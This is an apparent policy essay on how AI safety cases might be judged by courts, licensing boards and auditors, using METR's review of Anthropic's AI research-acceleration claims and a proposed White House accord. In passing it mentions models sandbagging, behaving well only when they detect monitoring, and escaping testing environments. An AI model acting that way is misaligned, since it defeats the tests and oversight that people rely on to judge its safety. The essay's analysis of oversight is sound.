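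The reviewers applied a much stricter standard than a civil court would. In the method they used, Assurance 2.0, a safety case succeeds only if no credible doubt remains that could change the conclusion. A board applying this standard could therefore accept that DeepMind was probably right about Gemini 2.5 Pro and still reject the company's safety case.

The reviewers also argued that tests of a product are never enough in a safety-critical industry, and that a developer should provide evidence about its organisation and procedures. Courts can't yet tell whether a model is sandbagging, but they are better equipped to examine evidence about the organisation, because they can read emails and question the engineer who decided to skip a test.

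### Other objections to a hearing

One objection is that nobody can calibrate an estimate of the risk of a catastrophe that has never happened. The nuclear licensing board had a similar problem with the F-16s, and built its estimate from recorded crashes and flights. A board could do the same for part of an AI safety case by asking how often agents have escaped from testing environments and how soon anyone noticed. But it would have no data on how often an escape leads to disaster. It might then hold that the applicant had not proved its figure, as the licensing board did with the figure for pilots steering away.

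If a model may behave differently during testing, a developer can rely less on its good test results. Many of the defeaters in the RobotCorp safety case would be enough to refute an argument based only on the model's inability to cause harm, but they matter less there because the company also relies on safeguards. Testers can check a safeguard by attacking it, even if nobody knows what the model's test results conceal. Records from real use would also help, though a sufficiently capable model might behave well there too whenever it detected signs of monitoring.

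The developer also holds most of the evidence. Barrett and colleagues accept that the developer may have to keep some of it confidential, but think it should say that this evidence exists, explain what the evidence supports, and show it to trusted reviewers where possible. A developer that needs a licence has a strong reason to agree, because it could be denied the licence if it refuses.

Speed is a harder problem. The six reviewers needed about four person-months for one round of comments, without hearing any witnesses. Their paper came out ten months after the date on the Gemini 2.5 Pro model card. Buhl and colleagues suggest writing an expiry condition into the safety case. In their sketch, the developer needs a new safety case after making more than a year's worth of expected improvements to the tools and prompts around the model, or after extra training that uses more than 10% of the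 original computing power. A board could approve such limits in advance and hold another hearing only when the developer exceeded them. Someone would have to check that the developer reported its changes honestly. A developer that improves its models every few weeks might still need hearings constantly.

Some evidence, such as a method for getting past a model's safeguards, would be dangerous to publish. A board can examine it in a closed session, as the nuclear board did in 2004. The challenger's experts can still dispute the evidence if they get clearance, but the public has to take more of the decision on trust.

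### METR's assessment of Anthropic

A recent dispute over a claim by Anthropic shows how much of this is possible without a court. The company's safety policy sets a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), Anthropic meets the threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much, and if AI is a plausible cause. In an August 2026 risk report, the company said publicly that it had not met the threshold. It added that it was "less confident in this assessment" than before, SiliconANGLE reported.

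METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, spent about 11 weeks checking. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave METR internal training data, interviews with researchers and benchmark scores for unreleased models. METR did not ask to use the unreleased models, and Anthropic could refuse individual requests.

METR published the results on November 5 in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Most of the team thought Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives the main estimate from benchmarks as 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Brinsa notes that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other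 assumptions about task difficulty, most of which fitted the data about equally well. METR subjectively estimated that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up.

The outcome would depend on which side had the burden of proof. If we loosely treat the confidence interval as a range of probabilities, there is roughly a 40% chance that the true figure was above 2. A challenger who had to prove on the benchmarks alone that Anthropic had crossed the line would narrowly lose. Anthropic would also lose if it had to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it had not crossed the line. Either way, the public would learn little more than that the figure was "about two".

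METR's main criticism was of how Anthropic had described the evidence. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. METR said that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring" (quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*).

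METR could say this because it had also read a private version, which Brinsa compares with the public one. The public version put the speed-up at "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just under 2. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor". METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

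A court would probably not call the public statement false, because Anthropic did think the figure was below 2 and had disclosed some doubt. But someone who read only the public version could not have known how close to 2 the company thought the figure was. The judge in California's case against Tesla looked at the overall impression Tesla's marketing gave, and Anthropic might do worse under that test than under a test of literal truth.

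### The redactions

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees the policy, said that the details were commercially sensitive and that publishing them risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. If a faster race is dangerous, publishing the details could do more harm than good, though a company that only wanted to protect its lead would give the same reason.

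METR had the right to say whether its findings depended on redacted material, and it described what it could not show. It still thought readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". In a lawsuit, an opposing expert could have seen the same evidence under a protective order and questioned METR about the 80% figure, but nobody outside the two organisations could do that here.

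Anthropic also decided how much power to give its reviewers, and the terms varied. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed its publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. METR takes no payment for its work, according to KSL, but AI companies give it access to their models and free use of them. METR also needs these companies to invite it back.

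This does not appear to have made METR timid. In May it had decided that the conclusion of Anthropic's February report, about the same kind of risk, was not adequately supported. METR (2026) thought that a staff survey Anthropic had cited provided little evidence because of its small sample and the way it framed the questions. METR also worked far faster than a court, publishing its review of the August report within about three months.

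At the start of November, before METR published, Anthropic warned investors in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on November 10, it said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than on what it had observed. METR's work may have contributed to this change, but Anthropic also had more information than METR, and it had legal reasons to be careful because it was about to sell shares to the public.

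### Franker safety cases or vaguer ones

Like a public warning, a frank safety case gives plaintiffs evidence of which dangers the company knew about. The company's lawyers may therefore want to shorten the list of unresolved objections to the safety argument, direct the safety work themselves so they can claim privilege, or replace "we have not ruled out sandbagging" with "we test our models rigorously".

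*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues the opposite, that developers who can document their decisions are better able to show that they were reasonable. It cites research on nuclear security in which judges, lawyers and insurers agreed that good governance records can substantially reduce liability. Such records should help a company that fixed the problems it found, but they offer less protection to one that released the product anyway.

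Hospitals provide some evidence from actual claims. The University of Michigan's health system began telling patients about medical errors and offering compensation when it was at fault. Allen Kachalia and colleagues reported in 2010 that new claims then fell from about 7 to 4.5 per 100,000 patient visits. The study had no comparison group, so other changes may explain some of the fall. Admitting an error to one patient also differs from publishing a list of weaknesses that every future plaintiff can read.

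The burden of proof probably matters more than the threat of a lawsuit. In an injury suit, the plaintiff has the burden, so a vague safety case does the developer little harm. In a licensing hearing, the developer has the burden, and a board can refuse the licence because the safety case never defined "severe harm". Lawsuits alone would therefore tend to produce vaguer safety cases, while licensing would give developers a reason to be specific. But a licence applicant would still have a reason to leave out a weakness that it thought nobody else would find.

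Lawmakers could also protect some candid statements from being used in lawsuits. In the United States, plaintiffs generally can't use the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports in a suit for damages, though they can use other evidence of the same facts. A similar rule could stop plaintiffs from quoting a developer's list of defeaters but let them obtain the test results behind it. It would need an exception for companies that listed a serious danger and did nothing about it.

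Anthropic's August report supports both sides. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz was grateful that the company had voluntarily disclosed alarming information. Yet the company was franker in private about how close it was to its threshold. Fear of lawsuits may have played no part in this, since the company also had competitors and future shareholders to consider.

### Who could hear the case

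| Possible adjudicator | When it would act | How it would get evidence | Whether an opponent takes part | If the safety case fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Court | Usually after harm or a misleading claim | Discovery | Yes | Damages, penalties or an injunction |
| Licensing board | Before the system operates | The applicant must prove its case | Yes, if one qualifies | No licence |
| Auditor under the White House accord | While the company operates | The company's cooperation | No | A report to the company's board |
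| Regulator under the bills in Congress | During development or before release | Government evaluations | Depends on the final law | The government could block the model |

Of these arrangements, only the White House accord is both designed for advanced AI and already in place. Six companies signed it in September 2026, and *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers, in which each company is to control and monitor its models, have an internal team check that the controls work, hire an outside auditor or evaluator to check them again, and appoint an independent board committee to make sure the company fixes any problems.

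The accord doesn't name a common auditor or a standard way of testing. Reuters reported on December 3 that the companies had agreed to hire their auditors by December 31, although minimum standards for internal controls are not due until January 31. The first auditors may start work without an agreed standard. Each company can also choose its own auditor, as BAE's customer did with QinetiQ. An auditor could still be very useful if it had as much access as METR and could publish what it found. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls for private auditors with deep, secure access to non-public information, who would publish conclusions that outsiders can rely on. But even a good auditor is not an adjudicator, because nobody argues the other side in an audit.

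Three proposals in Congress would go further, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations, and let the government block dangerous models, but none is law. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act is the closest to nuclear licensing because it would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. Altman's standard applies before training, so approval before release would come too late to meet it. It would also not cover a model that escapes during tests. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards, so its regulator might have to decide whether a model was too dangerous without a fixed limit.

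The third proposal, a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, would put government evaluators inside AI companies, where they could watch a model during development without waiting for a finished safety case. The draft would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against other people, so courts would still hear disputes after an accident. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

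Evaluators inside a company would solve much of the access problem, but they might come to see the company's work as their own. In the Private Fuel Storage case, Utah, an outside opponent, had to point out mistakes by the regulator's staff. A regulator could pay an outside team to write the risk case that Clymer and colleagues proposed. The review of DeepMind's argument took about four months of one person's time, which costs very little compared with training a frontier model.
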